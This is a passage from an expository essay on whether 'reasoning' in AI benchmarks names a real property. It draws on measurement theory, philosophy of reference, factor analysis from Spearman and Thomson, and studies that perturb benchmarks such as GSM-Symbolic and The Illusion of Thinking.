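The open thermoscope shows a weakness in the definition. Temperature and atmospheric pressure both affect the instrument's reading, so it is valid for both. It would still be valid for temperature in a deep cellar, where pressure accounts for nearly all the variation in the reading. Paul Newton objects in *The importance of ideas* that, on this definition, a test is valid for any attribute that affects its scores, even if so much else affects them that the test is useless for measuring that attribute. He adds that Borsboom and his co-authors are quite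 happy to accept this. They can accept it because they were defining validity, not saying which of several causes a word names. But their definition therefore does not solve the qua problem. A benchmark could be valid for reasoning, reading comprehension and knowledge of school mathematics all at once.

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden also limit their own causal claim, arguing that when a test compares people, the claim covers differences between them and not what goes on inside any one of them. The same should hold for models. If one model outscores another because it has more of some attribute, we still don't know what happens inside either when it solves a problem. To find out, we would need an account of the process, like the one for the balance beam.

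### Public standards

Michael Maraun, a Canadian psychologist, argued in 1998 that this kind of search is confused from the start. He took his argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had also inspired Malcolm. On this view, measuring means following rules. Laying a ruler along a table and reading off 80 centimetres counts as measuring its length because our rules say so, and nobody discovered that by experiment. Everyday psychological words also have rules, which children pick up as they learn to talk, but these are not rules for measuring anything. He concluded that studies cannot establish whether a questionnaire measures dominance, because only our rules for the word could settle that.

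A neuroscientist who claims to have found reasoning in the brain faces a version of this argument. To find it, she must already have been able to tell when people were reasoning, presumably because they gave reasons, drew conclusions and took back mistakes. If she later says that someone who does all this is not reasoning, because their brain lacks the process she found, Maraun can ask what entitles her to use the word that way.

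Putnam's answer is that people also had to recognise gold by fallible signs before they could analyse it. The argument he is answering shows only that inquiry has to start from public standards, not that those standards are always final. They have been final so far for dreaming, but they were not for gold.

Maraun's side can, however, point to a real difference between "reasoning" and "gold", which is that people often reason badly, whereas a sample of gold cannot be bad at being gold. In Peter Wason's well-known puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people are asked which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets this right, and many choose E and 4. If the standard for good reasoning were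 whatever most people do, E and 4 would be an acceptable answer. We call it wrong because we judge it by logic, and logicians did not arrive at their rules by studying a sample of reasoners.

This shows that no hidden process determines what counts as *good* reasoning, but it may not tell us what counts as reasoning at all. The people who chose E and 4 were presumably reasoning, just not very well, as someone with indigestion is still digesting. "Reasoning" could therefore name a process even though we need logic to say when the process has gone wrong.

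*Wittgenstein Problem and the Methods of Psychology* (Jost and Gustafson, 1998) is a reply to Maraun, with a subtitle about how grammar depends on facts. Grammar is Wittgenstein's term for the rules of a word's use. Wittgenstein gave the example that if lumps of cheese grew and shrank for no reason, weighing cheese to set its price would be pointless. He also remarked, in a passage that Dearden uses against Malcolm, that people may define a thing tomorrow by what they merely observe alongside it today. If so, the rules for "reasoning" could change as people learn more about brains and models. Maraun could accept this and still insist that people would be changing the rules rather than discovering what they had meant all along.

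### A place in a network

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl took a third approach in 1955, in the paper that made "construct validity" a standard term. They thought a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of laws and expected correlations that connects it with other constructs and with things people can observe. On this approach, defining reasoning means saying what it should and shouldn't correlate with.

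Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies this to language models. He begins with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory come next, and a single general factor is at the top. A benchmark-maker would work through four steps:

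1. Write down the network, including the tasks that make up reasoning and how reasoning should relate to other abilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that its items are representative, that the models have not seen them, and that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and test whether it rises and falls with working memory, as the theory predicts, and is unrelated to emotional intelligence.
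4. If the results do not fit, change the benchmarks or the network.

Freiesleben prefers this to Borsboom's approach because it involves no claim that anything inside the model corresponds to "reasoning". He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways we associate with reasoning. He thinks most of the mechanisms researchers have found inside models, such as one for adding numbers, are too narrow to help. He also thinks it would be too restrictive to stop talking about models' capabilities just because Borsboom's conditions fail, since such talk helps people describe and predict what models do.

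The word "reasoning" can be useful even if it does not describe what is really going on. Sailors, for example, can plan around the time of sunrise although the sun does not rise.

Borsboom and his colleagues objected in 2004 that hardly any psychological term has a network detailed enough to single it out. Suppose a network contains only the claims that reasoning and working memory go together and that neither has anything to do with emotional intelligence. Both claims stay true if we swap the words "reasoning" and "working memory", so the network cannot distinguish the two abilities. Freiesleben answers that networks for models can be much richer, because a researcher can give the same model a thousand tests, which no human volunteer would sit through. Connecting each ability to its own tasks also distinguishes them, since syllogisms belong to reasoning and repeating digits backwards belongs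 to working memory.

The fourth step raises a more serious difficulty. Freiesleben says that revising the network revises the meaning of the construct, and that researchers with different networks have different conceptions of reasoning. Putnam argued against this idea when he insisted that a chemist with a new theory of acids has learned something about acids. The idea is also close to Bridgman's doctrine, except that Bridgman thought the meaning changed with the instrument rather than the theory. On this view, two laboratories that seemed to disagree about whether reasoning depends on working memory would not really be disagreeing, because each would mean something different by "reasoning".

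A paper that Freiesleben cites shows why this is awkward. In 1990 Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal asked in their title whether reasoning ability is little more than working-memory capacity. They were asking whether two terms might stand for nearly the same thing, as "beta particle" and "electron" turned out to. The question makes sense if both terms refer to something. But if each term has only a place in a network, and the places differ, the answer is no before anyone collects data.

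A supporter of networks can avoid this by following David Lewis and letting "reasoning" refer to whatever comes closest to making the network's claims true. The network then fixes the reference without being the meaning, so researchers can discover that parts of it were false. Freiesleben doesn't do this because he wants to avoid commitments about what exists. But he accepts that if there is a causal structure behind the scores, the correlations should show traces of it. His four steps would be just as useful to someone who hoped to find such a structure.

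### Clusters and mixtures

On all three approaches, "reasoning" could still name a kind whose members share no single essential property. Richard Boyd described such kinds. Each member has most of a family of properties, and some mechanism tends to keep those properties together. Biological species are his main example. Nearly all tigers have stripes, four legs and a taste for meat, and interbreeding and shared ancestry explain why these traits occur together. A tiger without stripes is still a tiger. But features that occur together only by accident do not make a kind, however many there are.

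A cluster for reasoning might include working in steps, coping with unfamiliar problems, ignoring irrelevant details, noticing counterexamples and being able to say why a conclusion follows. In people, these tend to go together, perhaps because each person uses one brain with a limited short-term memory for all of them, and schools teach several of them at once. If so, they may not go together in a model, which has a different sort of memory and learned from different material. A model might cope well with unfamiliar problems but be easily misled by an irrelevant detail. Boyd's account would then give no clear answer about whether it reasons. This seems right, and for practical purposes a list of what the model can and cannot do would be more informative than the word "reasoning".

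The human cases may already involve more than one process. Marilyn Ford reported in 1995 that people solve syllogisms in at least two ways. Given the premises that all artists are beekeepers and all beekeepers are chemists, some people picture or draw one shape inside another. Others substitute terms, much as in algebra, replacing "beekeepers" with "chemists" in the first premise. Both methods give the right conclusion here, that all artists are chemists. If we wanted "reasoning" to name the process that people use, we would have to specify which people's process we meant.

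Reasoning could still be a single kind of thing, unlike jade, which is two different minerals. Both methods may be versions of something more general, such as keeping track of what the premises allow. But this describes what the process does rather than what it is made of, and whether we accept such descriptions matters a great deal when we ask whether machines reason.

### Human samples and machine samples

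For most of the word's history, people have applied "reasoning" to one another. Suppose this fixed its reference, so that the word stands for whatever single process mainly explains how people work things out. Suppose there is such a process, and that a language model gets the same scores as people on reasoning tests by a quite different one. Then we would be wrong to call what the model does "reasoning", even though it passes our tests and the word comes naturally, just as we would be wrong to call the liquid on Twin Earth "water".

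Each of these suppositions could be false. Ford's results are evidence against a single process, at least at the level of detail she studied. Experiments on models would have to settle whether a given model uses a different one. The argument also assumes that two reasoners must share a process in the way that two glasses of water share a composition, and Putnam's own work suggests otherwise. In the 1960s he was the leading defender of functionalism, the view that what makes something a pain or a belief is the role it plays rather than what it is made of. He thought an octopus could be in pain although its brain is very different from ours. So one can consistently be an externalist about "water" and hold that a machine could reason.

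The reference of "reasoning" may also have changed. Around 2024, developers began to use "reasoning models" for language models they had trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. This gave the word a new set of samples, all of them machines. Reference can change without anyone intending it. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" seems to have first named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo meant to use the name as others did but applied it to the island by mistake, and today it names the island. If most of what AI researchers believe about "reasoning" now comes from watching reasoning models, their word may have changed reference in the same way. The people in Koch and Wiegmann's study would say roughly the same about "water".

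But a new phrase doesn't always change the meaning of the words inside it. An electric eel is not an eel, and its name hasn't changed what "eel" means. "Reasoning model" could likewise name a real class of systems without implying that they reason. We can tell whether people are using the phrase only as a label by what they infer from it. An engineer who says that a reasoning model costs more to run because it writes more text is using it as a label. A manager who hears that a model reasons well, and concludes that it will notice when a contract contradicts itself, is relying on what she knows about people. Freiesleben thinks this second kind of inference is almost irresistible, which is one of his reasons for starting from a human network. If the reference of "reasoning" has shifted, what the manager knows about people no longer supports her conclusion, even though the sentence she heard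 may be true.

If "reasoning" names a function, a person and a model could both reason in the same sense, but we would have to say which function. If it is only giving the same answers to the same questions, almost anything counts. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible hour-long conversation and looks up what to say next. It would talk as sensibly as we do, but hardly anyone would say it was thinking. If we instead require the same steps in the same order, with the same mistakes when tired, no machine will count, and perhaps few other people will either.

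Arithmetic suggests something in between. To work out 47 + 38, one person adds 7 and 8 and carries the 1, another moves 2 from the 47 to the 38 and adds 45 and 40, and a calculator uses binary. All three are adding. Someone who has memorised a 10,000-entry table of the sums of every two numbers below 100 can also answer 85, but she is remembering. We can show this by asking for 4,718 + 3,856. The other three will get 8,574, but her table has no entry for it. "Adding" covers many mechanisms, but it excludes hers because hers fails on new cases. "Reasoning" could likewise name a real property of a system, one that no single answer reveals and that we could be wrong about, even if no single mechanism underlies it.

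### Flies that decide

Biologists faced this problem before AI researchers did, since they routinely write that bacteria communicate and that neurons expect rewards. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that biologists often mean this literally, and that the words refer to the same things as they do when applied to people. Her main evidence is that scientists now extend such words to new cases based on mathematical models instead of a general impression of similarity.

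Decision-making is one of her examples. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed for people making quick choices, evidence for one option over the other builds up at an average rate *v*, with random noise of size *s*. The person chooses when the total reaches +*a* for the right option or −*a* for the wrong one. From this it follows that

chance of choosing correctly = 1/(1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²)),

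average time to choose = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*va*/*s*²).

With *a* and *s* set to 1, an easy choice with *v* = 2 is correct 98% of the time and takes 0.48 units of time. A harder one with *v* = 0.5 is correct 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units. In 2014 a group at Oxford reported the same pattern in fruit flies choosing between two strengths of a smell, one of which they had learned to avoid. The closer the two strengths were, the longer the flies took and the more mistakes they made, and the same kind of model fit the results. Figdor concludes that the flies are deciding. She also thinks we should stop treating the human case as the standard for every other case.

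A shared equation is not enough to show that the fly and the person both decide. The same formulas describe a speck of dust drifting between two walls until it hits one, and the speck is not deciding anything. Unlike the speck, the fly and the person each build up a quantity that carries information about the two options, and they act on it when it reaches the limit. The model therefore supports the word "decide" only together with an account of what its terms stand for.

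With that addition, Figdor's approach is the most promising way to extend "reasoning" to machines, because it would replace an argument about words with something people could check. It needs a model of human reasoning as precise as the one for quick choices, but psychologists haven't agreed on one. Their competing theories include some in which people apply formal rules and others in which people imagine possible situations. A language model might fit one of these theories and not another.

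For now, the best guide to what researchers mean by "reasoning" is which cases they exclude. They withdraw the word when a model turns out to have memorised the answers, as Wu and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and teachers do the same with students. But they rarely withdraw it just because a system runs on a computer. So they seem to care about function, including how a system gets its answers. They are much less consistent about search. Chollet did not want to credit a program that tries thousands of rules until one fits, yet a person stuck on a puzzle also tries one idea after another, though they try fewer and guess better where to start. The way people used the word before such programs existed doesn't seem to settle how many guesses are too many.

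## What correlations between test scores can show

The owner of the thermoscope could tell that his word named temperature, not *T*/*P*, because the butter, the snow and the feel of the room changed along with the reading. Similarly, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the same is true of AI models and benchmarks. If ordinary usage doesn't settle what "reasoning" names, perhaps these correlations can, by showing that a single quantity underlies the scores.

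### From correlations to a common factor

The British psychologist Charles Spearman put this inference into mathematical form in 1904. He supposed that a person's score on each test has two parts, one that depends on an ability common to all the tests and one that belongs to that test alone:

*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*g* + *e*ᵢ.

Here *g* is the person's level of the common ability, λᵢ is the loading of test *i*, or how strongly it depends on *g*, and *e*ᵢ covers everything else, including luck. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores go together. If the scores and *g* are on a standard scale, and the *e*'s are uncorrelated with *g* and each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 will have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

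In practice, researchers know the correlations and have to work back to the loadings. For the first test,

λ₁² = *r*₁₂*r*₁₃/*r*₂₃ = 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81,

so its loading is 0.9. This calculation works for most sets of three positive correlations, so three tests are usually too few to show that the model is wrong. Four are enough, because the model then requires that *r*₁₃*r*₂₄ = *r*₁₄*r*₂₃. A fourth test with a loading of 0.6 would correlate with the others at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42, and both products come to 0.3024. If they differed by more than chance would explain, one factor would not be enough. With dozens of tests, a computer searches for the loadings that come closest to reproducing all the correlations at once. The unobserved variable that they are loadings on is called a common factor.

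This rests on a sensible idea about causes, which Borsboom and colleagues call local independence. Among people with the same level of *g*, a high score on one test should not help us predict scores on another. Similarly, if we already know how warm a room is, soft butter doesn't help us predict whether the snow on someone's boots will melt. Borsboom and colleagues treat a good fit as evidence for a common cause but accept that it can't prove there is one.

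A general factor is weak evidence of a common cause, because such a factor can very easily turn up without one. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, the algebra guarantees a general factor on which every test loads positively. He generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and on average a single factor described 47% of the variance (the spread in the scores). He also analysed ten facts about different models of car. The main factor rose with price, weight, length and horsepower and fell with fuel economy, so it amounted to the size of the car. It is a useful summary of these features, but not a part of the car that causes them.

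### Thomson's dice

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916) used dice to produce the pattern of products that Spearman believed could arise only from a general factor. Thomson made up ten "tests", and a "boy's" score on each was the total shown by certain dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test each. The other 36 counted towards several, but none towards more than five. Two tests correlated because they shared some dice. For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, with 5 in common, which gives a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

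Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. Spearman's formula, which should give about 1 if there is a general factor, averaged 1.04 on these scores. Thomson also calculated the correlations that his arrangement would produce in the long run. They differed from those a real general factor would produce by only 0.016 on average, and he estimated that telling the two apart would take more than a thousand boys.

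Spearman complained that Thomson had rigged the arrangement, which was true, since Thomson had chosen which dice each test would share. Thomson replied that a rigged arrangement was enough to show that the formula could not detect a general factor. He later found a version that needed no rigging. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out the mathematics. Suppose the mind contains *N* small elements, which Thomson called bonds, and that a person who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in any other. Each test draws on them at random, and test *i* uses a proportion *p*ᵢ. Two tests will then share about *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*N* elements, and their correlation will be

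*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*N*/√(*p*ᵢ*N* × *p*ⱼ*N*) = √(*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ).

Let there be 10,000 elements, and let three tests draw on 81%, 64% and 49% of them.

| Tests | Elements each one uses | Elements in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 8,100 and 6,400 | 5,184 | 0.72 |
| First and third | 8,100 and 4,900 | 3,969 | 0.63 |
| Second and third | 6,400 and 4,900 | 3,136 | 0.56 |

A single ability with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 produced the same correlations. A fourth test that used 36% of the elements would also pass Spearman's check on products. So someone who has only the correlations can't tell whether the scores depend on one ability or on thousands of elements.

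About 2,540 elements are common to all three tests, but almost none would be common to a much larger set of tests, which is a reason not to equate them with the general ability. If ten tests each draw on half the stock, every pair will correlate at about 0.5, although only about ten of the 10,000 elements will be in all ten tests. Shalizi ran a simulation of this kind with 11 tests, 1,000 imaginary people and 2,766 independent abilities. A single factor described 47.8% of the variance, and the scores passed a standard check for having only one factor.

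They passed the check, but real intelligence tests fail it, as Shalizi admits. Thomson's model in its simplest form is therefore probably false of people, and so is Spearman's. Thomson had shown that the correlations left open whether general ability was real, and he warned readers not to conclude that it was a fiction.

### Is the stock itself an ability?

Raymond Cattell, one of Spearman's pupils, remembered feeling "something near panic" when he first met Thomson's argument. Tredoux thinks he need not have worried, because Thomson had only divided Spearman's general factor into small parts. In Thomson's model any test may draw on any element, so Tredoux treats each element as a small piece of general ability, and the proportion of elements a test uses as its loading on *g*.

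Thomson's model does contain a quantity that behaves as *g* should, which is the sum of a person's strengths in all 10,000 elements. Each test's correlation with that total is √*p*, which for the three tests is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Among people with the same total, the tests are on average uncorrelated, as local independence requires. A word introduced through the tests could therefore name this total.

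This quantity can be real even though it is a total. The temperature of a gas is real, and it reflects the average energy of an enormous number of molecules. But gas molecules keep colliding and exchanging energy, so two samples of the same gas at the same temperature and pressure behave alike. Thomson's elements don't exchange anything. Two people with the same total may be strong in different elements, and about half the variation in scores on the third test is unrelated to the total. The total is more like a family's wealth, which is a real amount and helps predict what they can afford, but isn't a further thing they own besides the house, the car and the savings.

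Tredoux is right that Thomson did not get a general factor from chance alone, because every test had to be able to draw on the same stock of unrelated capacities. Still, such a stock is very different from a single capacity. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), which compares the two models in detail, calls them "statistically indistinguishable" but says they give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

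### Abilities that help each other

Spearman and Thomson both explained correlations between test scores by something the tests draw on in common. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed that the correlations could arise without a common source, because abilities that start out unrelated help each other grow. For instance, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches her more words. The researchers called this mutualism and borrowed their equations from ecology, where two species can help each other thrive.

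A small example shows how it works. Let *K*₁, *K*₂ and *K*₃ be the levels that three abilities would reach on their own, and suppose that these vary equally from person to person and are uncorrelated. Each ability also gains a fifth of the level of the other two, so that once growth has finished,

*x*₁ = *K*₁ + 0.2(*x*₂ + *x*₃),

and likewise for *x*₂ and *x*₃. Solving the three equations gives

*x*₁ = 1.11*K*₁ + 0.28*K*₂ + 0.28*K*₃.

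Each finished ability contains some of the other two, and every pair correlates at 0.5. A factor analyst who saw only the finished abilities would report a single factor with a loading of about 0.71 on each. But before the abilities started to interact, no quantity existed that could correspond to that factor.

Something similar could happen while a developer trains a language model, if practice at writing code made the model better at logic and vice versa. It would be hard to say what "general ability" named in such a model. The term might name the cluster of abilities, since they would support each other much as the traits in one of Boyd's clusters do, but it would not name a cause that had been there all along.

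### Factors in AI benchmark scores

Researchers have applied these methods to AI models since at least 2023. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes three early studies, by Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Ruan and colleagues, and adds a much larger one. Two of these studies used exploratory factor analysis, which finds whatever factors best fit the data. Ilić and Gignac used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify beforehand which tests belong to which factor. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, a related technique that does not account for errors specific to one test.

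| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | About 30 | Exploratory | 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory | 66% of the variance |
| Ruan and colleagues (2024) | 77 | 7 | Principal components | About 80% of the variance |
| Kearns (2025) | 4,395 | 19 | Exploratory | 72% of the shared variance |

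The percentages are not strictly comparable, because some are shares of the total variance and others are shares of only the variance the tests have in common. But in each of the last three studies, one dimension dominates. Ilić and Gignac called theirs "Artificial General Ability".

Kearns's tests were tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that was difficult for earlier models. The tasks include spotting fallacies, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The correlation between two tasks averaged 0.64. It ranged from 0.11, between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying, to 0.93, between two tasks about looking up the properties of listed objects. The scores came from a public leaderboard of open models that stopped taking entries in March 2025, partly because its tests did not cover the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer systems. The results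 are therefore weak evidence about today's leading models.

Kearns argues that the dominant factor is really a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, and size (measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) accounts for 47% of the variation in the factor. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the corresponding figure was 25%. Kearns therefore built a second analysis that took size into account. It also replaced each score *B* with a quantity that depends on

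log((*B* − *c*)/(1 − *B*)),

where *c* is the score that guessing would earn. On a task with two possible answers, this makes a rise from 90% to 95% count for twice as much as a rise from 70% to 75%. In the new analysis, no factor dominated. The three largest had 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

Kearns concludes that size had created the illusion of a general factor. But when Kearns tried the new spacing without any allowance for size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of spacing alone had already broken up the dominant factor. This result is stranger than the one Kearns emphasises, because the new spacing keeps the models in the same order on every task but changes how many large factors there seem to be. When Thomson the physicist changed the spacing of degrees, hotter things also stayed hotter, but the change didn't raise the question of whether there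 were two temperatures.

Analysts can also choose among different factors, even when they keep the spacing fixed. If two factors reproduce a set of correlations, so do many other pairs, such as a pair based on their sum and difference. A "verbal" and a "mathematical" factor may therefore fit a set of scores exactly as well as a "general" factor and a second one for being better at words than at numbers. The software picks a pair using a rule meant to make the factors easy to interpret.

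### Size, training and shared data

Size does not fully explain the correlations between tasks. When Kearns subtracted what size predicts from each score, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and tried to predict the best scores on it. For every task, factors found from the other 18 gave better predictions than size alone. The models must differ in some other way that affects many tasks at once.

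The most obvious candidate is the amount of training text. The computation used to train a language model is roughly six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in that text. Meta trained the smallest of its first Llama models, with 7 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. The models are nearly the same size, but the second took well over 15 times as much computation. An analysis that adjusts only for size would leave nearly all of the effect of that difference in the scores.

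Suppose that training compute improves every skill separately, so that each standardized test score is 0.8 times the standardized logarithm of compute plus something unrelated to the other scores. Any two tests will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a factor analyst will find a strong general factor, but the correlations will vanish among models with equal compute. The factor would have a single real cause, but people who say that a model reasons well don't mean that it was trained with a lot of compute. Scores in spelling, long division and the long jump would similarly correlate among children aged 4 to 14, because older children are better at all three.

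However, a factor can rise with compute without being only a measure of compute. A thermometer in a pot reads higher the longer the pot stands on the fire, but it measures temperature, not time. Extra compute may give a model more of some general ability, which then raises all its scores. If so, models with equal compute should still differ in that ability, and those with more of it should tend to score higher on every test. If compute instead improves each skill separately, we should not see that pattern. Kearns's remaining correlation of 0.48 is consistent with a general ability, but it can't rule out the other explanation because it controls for parameters and not for training text.

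Shared training data could have the same effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete problems from a well-known set word for word, and a developer whose training text contains one benchmark's questions has probably collected others. Its models would then do well on several tests for a reason unrelated to reasoning. Benchmarks also share material with each other. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring what Matters* that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier ones. This is close to Thomson's picture, with questions and facts in place of his elements. Kearns did not test how much of the correlation comes from shared data, which would be hard to do for most models without knowing what they were trained on.

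Two other features of the leaderboard probably raise the correlations. All 19 tasks were multiple choice, so a model that was bad at picking a letter would lose marks on every one. The 4,395 models are also not independent, because many entries on such leaderboards are modified versions of a few popular models, and versions of the same model tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from the same project and kept only 591, largely to remove near-duplicates.

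### Which factor is reasoning?

Even if a factor survived all this, researchers would still have to choose its name, because the mathematics does not determine one. Burnell and colleagues found three factors and called one of them "Reasoning" because it had high loadings on mathematics problems and on tasks that the first author had labelled as inductive reasoning. But tasks labelled as *deductive* reasoning loaded on a different factor, which they called "Comprehension", so a logician might reasonably have swapped the two names.

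Ilić and Gignac tried to fit separate factors for fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge and other abilities from the theory of human intelligence, but could not get an acceptable fit. In Kearns's final analysis, logical deduction and the detection of fallacies fell under the same factor as sarcasm and funny misspellings of names, while tracking shuffled objects fell under another. If "reasoning" names one of the causes of these scores, none of the four analyses has isolated it.

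Factor scores also differ from temperatures in that they describe a person only relative to other people. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences*, points out that if John scores 1 on the *g* factor, this means only that he is ahead of about 84% of the population. We could reduce his score to 0 without changing him by making everyone else cleverer. Borsboom thinks that if everyone else died, "*g*-factor" would become "referentially defective", since it stands for a pattern of differences between people and there would be no differences left. The name of a factor derived from leaderboard scores would become defective in the same way if only one model were left.

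If this means that nothing in John could be what the factor reflects, it goes too far. His rank in height also depends on other people, but his height does not, and we can measure it with a ruler when he is alone. Borsboom finds a reading purely in terms of differences unsatisfying, and says only that the statistics do not rule it out. The practical difficulty is that we have no equivalent of the ruler for *g* or for any factor in AI scores.

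### How often benchmarks say what they measure

Correlations are more useful for ruling things out. If two tests of mathematical reasoning hardly correlated, at least one would be a poor measure of it, or there would be no single thing to measure. If they correlated no better with each other than with a history quiz, we would have little reason to think that mathematical reasoning was separate from what the quiz measures. Psychologists call the first a check of convergent validity and the second a check of discriminant validity. The result can depend on which cases we include, since hardness tests agree with each other on steel but not on rubber.

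To check correlations between test scores, a researcher needs some idea of which tests are meant to measure the same thing. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score supports, at most, an estimate of how well a model would do on new questions of the same kind. To draw a conclusion about a construct, researchers need extra assumptions, which they should state and defend.

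Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Reasoning was among the most popular subjects, at 18.5%. The papers defined what they were measuring in 78.2% of cases, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had an uncontested definition. About half the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These figures are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

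A test can measure a real quantity before anyone has defined it, as the history of temperature shows. A bigger concern is that 61.2% of the benchmarks treated their subject as a combination of several abilities. The total score on such a test doesn't refer to any single ability, even if each part measures something real. Only 35.2% of the benchmark papers compared their results with another benchmark for something similar, so readers of most of the papers can't tell whether a second test of the same ability would rank the models in the same order.

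## What changing the test or the model can show

Spearman's single ability and Thomson's thousands of elements predict the same correlations, but different effects from changing one of the causes. In Spearman's model, raising a person's general ability by one standard deviation raises the three test scores by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 standard deviations, which are their loadings. In Thomson's model, strengthening one of the 10,000 elements by the same amount raises the score on a test that uses it by only about a hundredth of a standard deviation, and scores on tests that don't use it stay the same. Nobody can make either change in a person, but with an AI model, researchers can change the questions, the software around the model, and the numbers inside it.

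If "reasoning" names a single quantity inside a model, then changing that quantity should change the scores on all reasoning tests, while scores on tests of other things, such as spelling, should barely change. Changing an irrelevant feature of a test, such as the names in a word problem, should not affect the scores.

| What researchers change | If there is one property | If there are several | If there is none |
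|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature of the questions | Scores stay the same | Scores stay the same | Scores shift |
| One variable inside the model | All reasoning scores move, others don't | Some reasoning scores move and others don't | Only scores on closely similar tasks move |

To show that reasoning tests measure something specific to reasoning, a change to the model should lower reasoning scores and leave scores on tests of other abilities unchanged. Switching off the computer fails this condition because it lowers the spelling score along with every reasoning score.

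### New names, new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 school arithmetic problems from a popular benchmark and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. They filled in the blanks 50 times to get 50 versions of the test. Most of the models scored lower on average on the new versions than on the original, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. We would expect this if the models partly remembered the original problems. The score of GPT-4o, the strongest general model of the time, hardly dropped.

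The paper also stressed how much a model's score varied from version to version. Gemma 2 9B, a small model, scored about 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst, but luck could easily explain that gap. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. Luck has a smaller effect if the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong, but a 12-point gap is still not much evidence of anything but luck. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, as when 3 × 4 becomes 17 × 38.

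The most striking result came from adding an irrelevant fact to word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, and some models wrongly subtracted the five small kiwis. With such facts added, accuracy fell by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview and by about 65 for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that had the largest drop. This is evidence against the idea that these models' scores tracked a single ability to work out what follows from what. However, school problems seldom contain irrelevant facts, and a pupil might also assume that the five kiwis were mentioned for a reason. The models date from 2024, so the result is evidence about what that benchmark measured then, not about what current models can do.

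Researchers can't easily be sure that a change to a test has left its difficulty the same. They often judge difficulty by how well people do. For the second version of ARC-AGI, Chollet and colleagues kept only tasks that at least two ordinary people had solved, out of the 2 to 10 who tried each one. But questions that people find equally easy may not be equally easy for a model.

### More discs

A second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, made puzzles longer without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. Someone who understands the method for five discs can use it for ten. The models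 did well on small stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones, and they wrote less reasoning as the stacks approached the size at which they failed.

Alex Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as an author. He argued that the models had run out of room to write down all the moves, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. Models wrote a correct program when asked for one that would print the moves for 15 discs.

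A follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), partly supported each side. When the researchers removed the impossible river-crossing puzzles, models solved others with more than 100 pairs of travellers. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, which takes only 255 moves.

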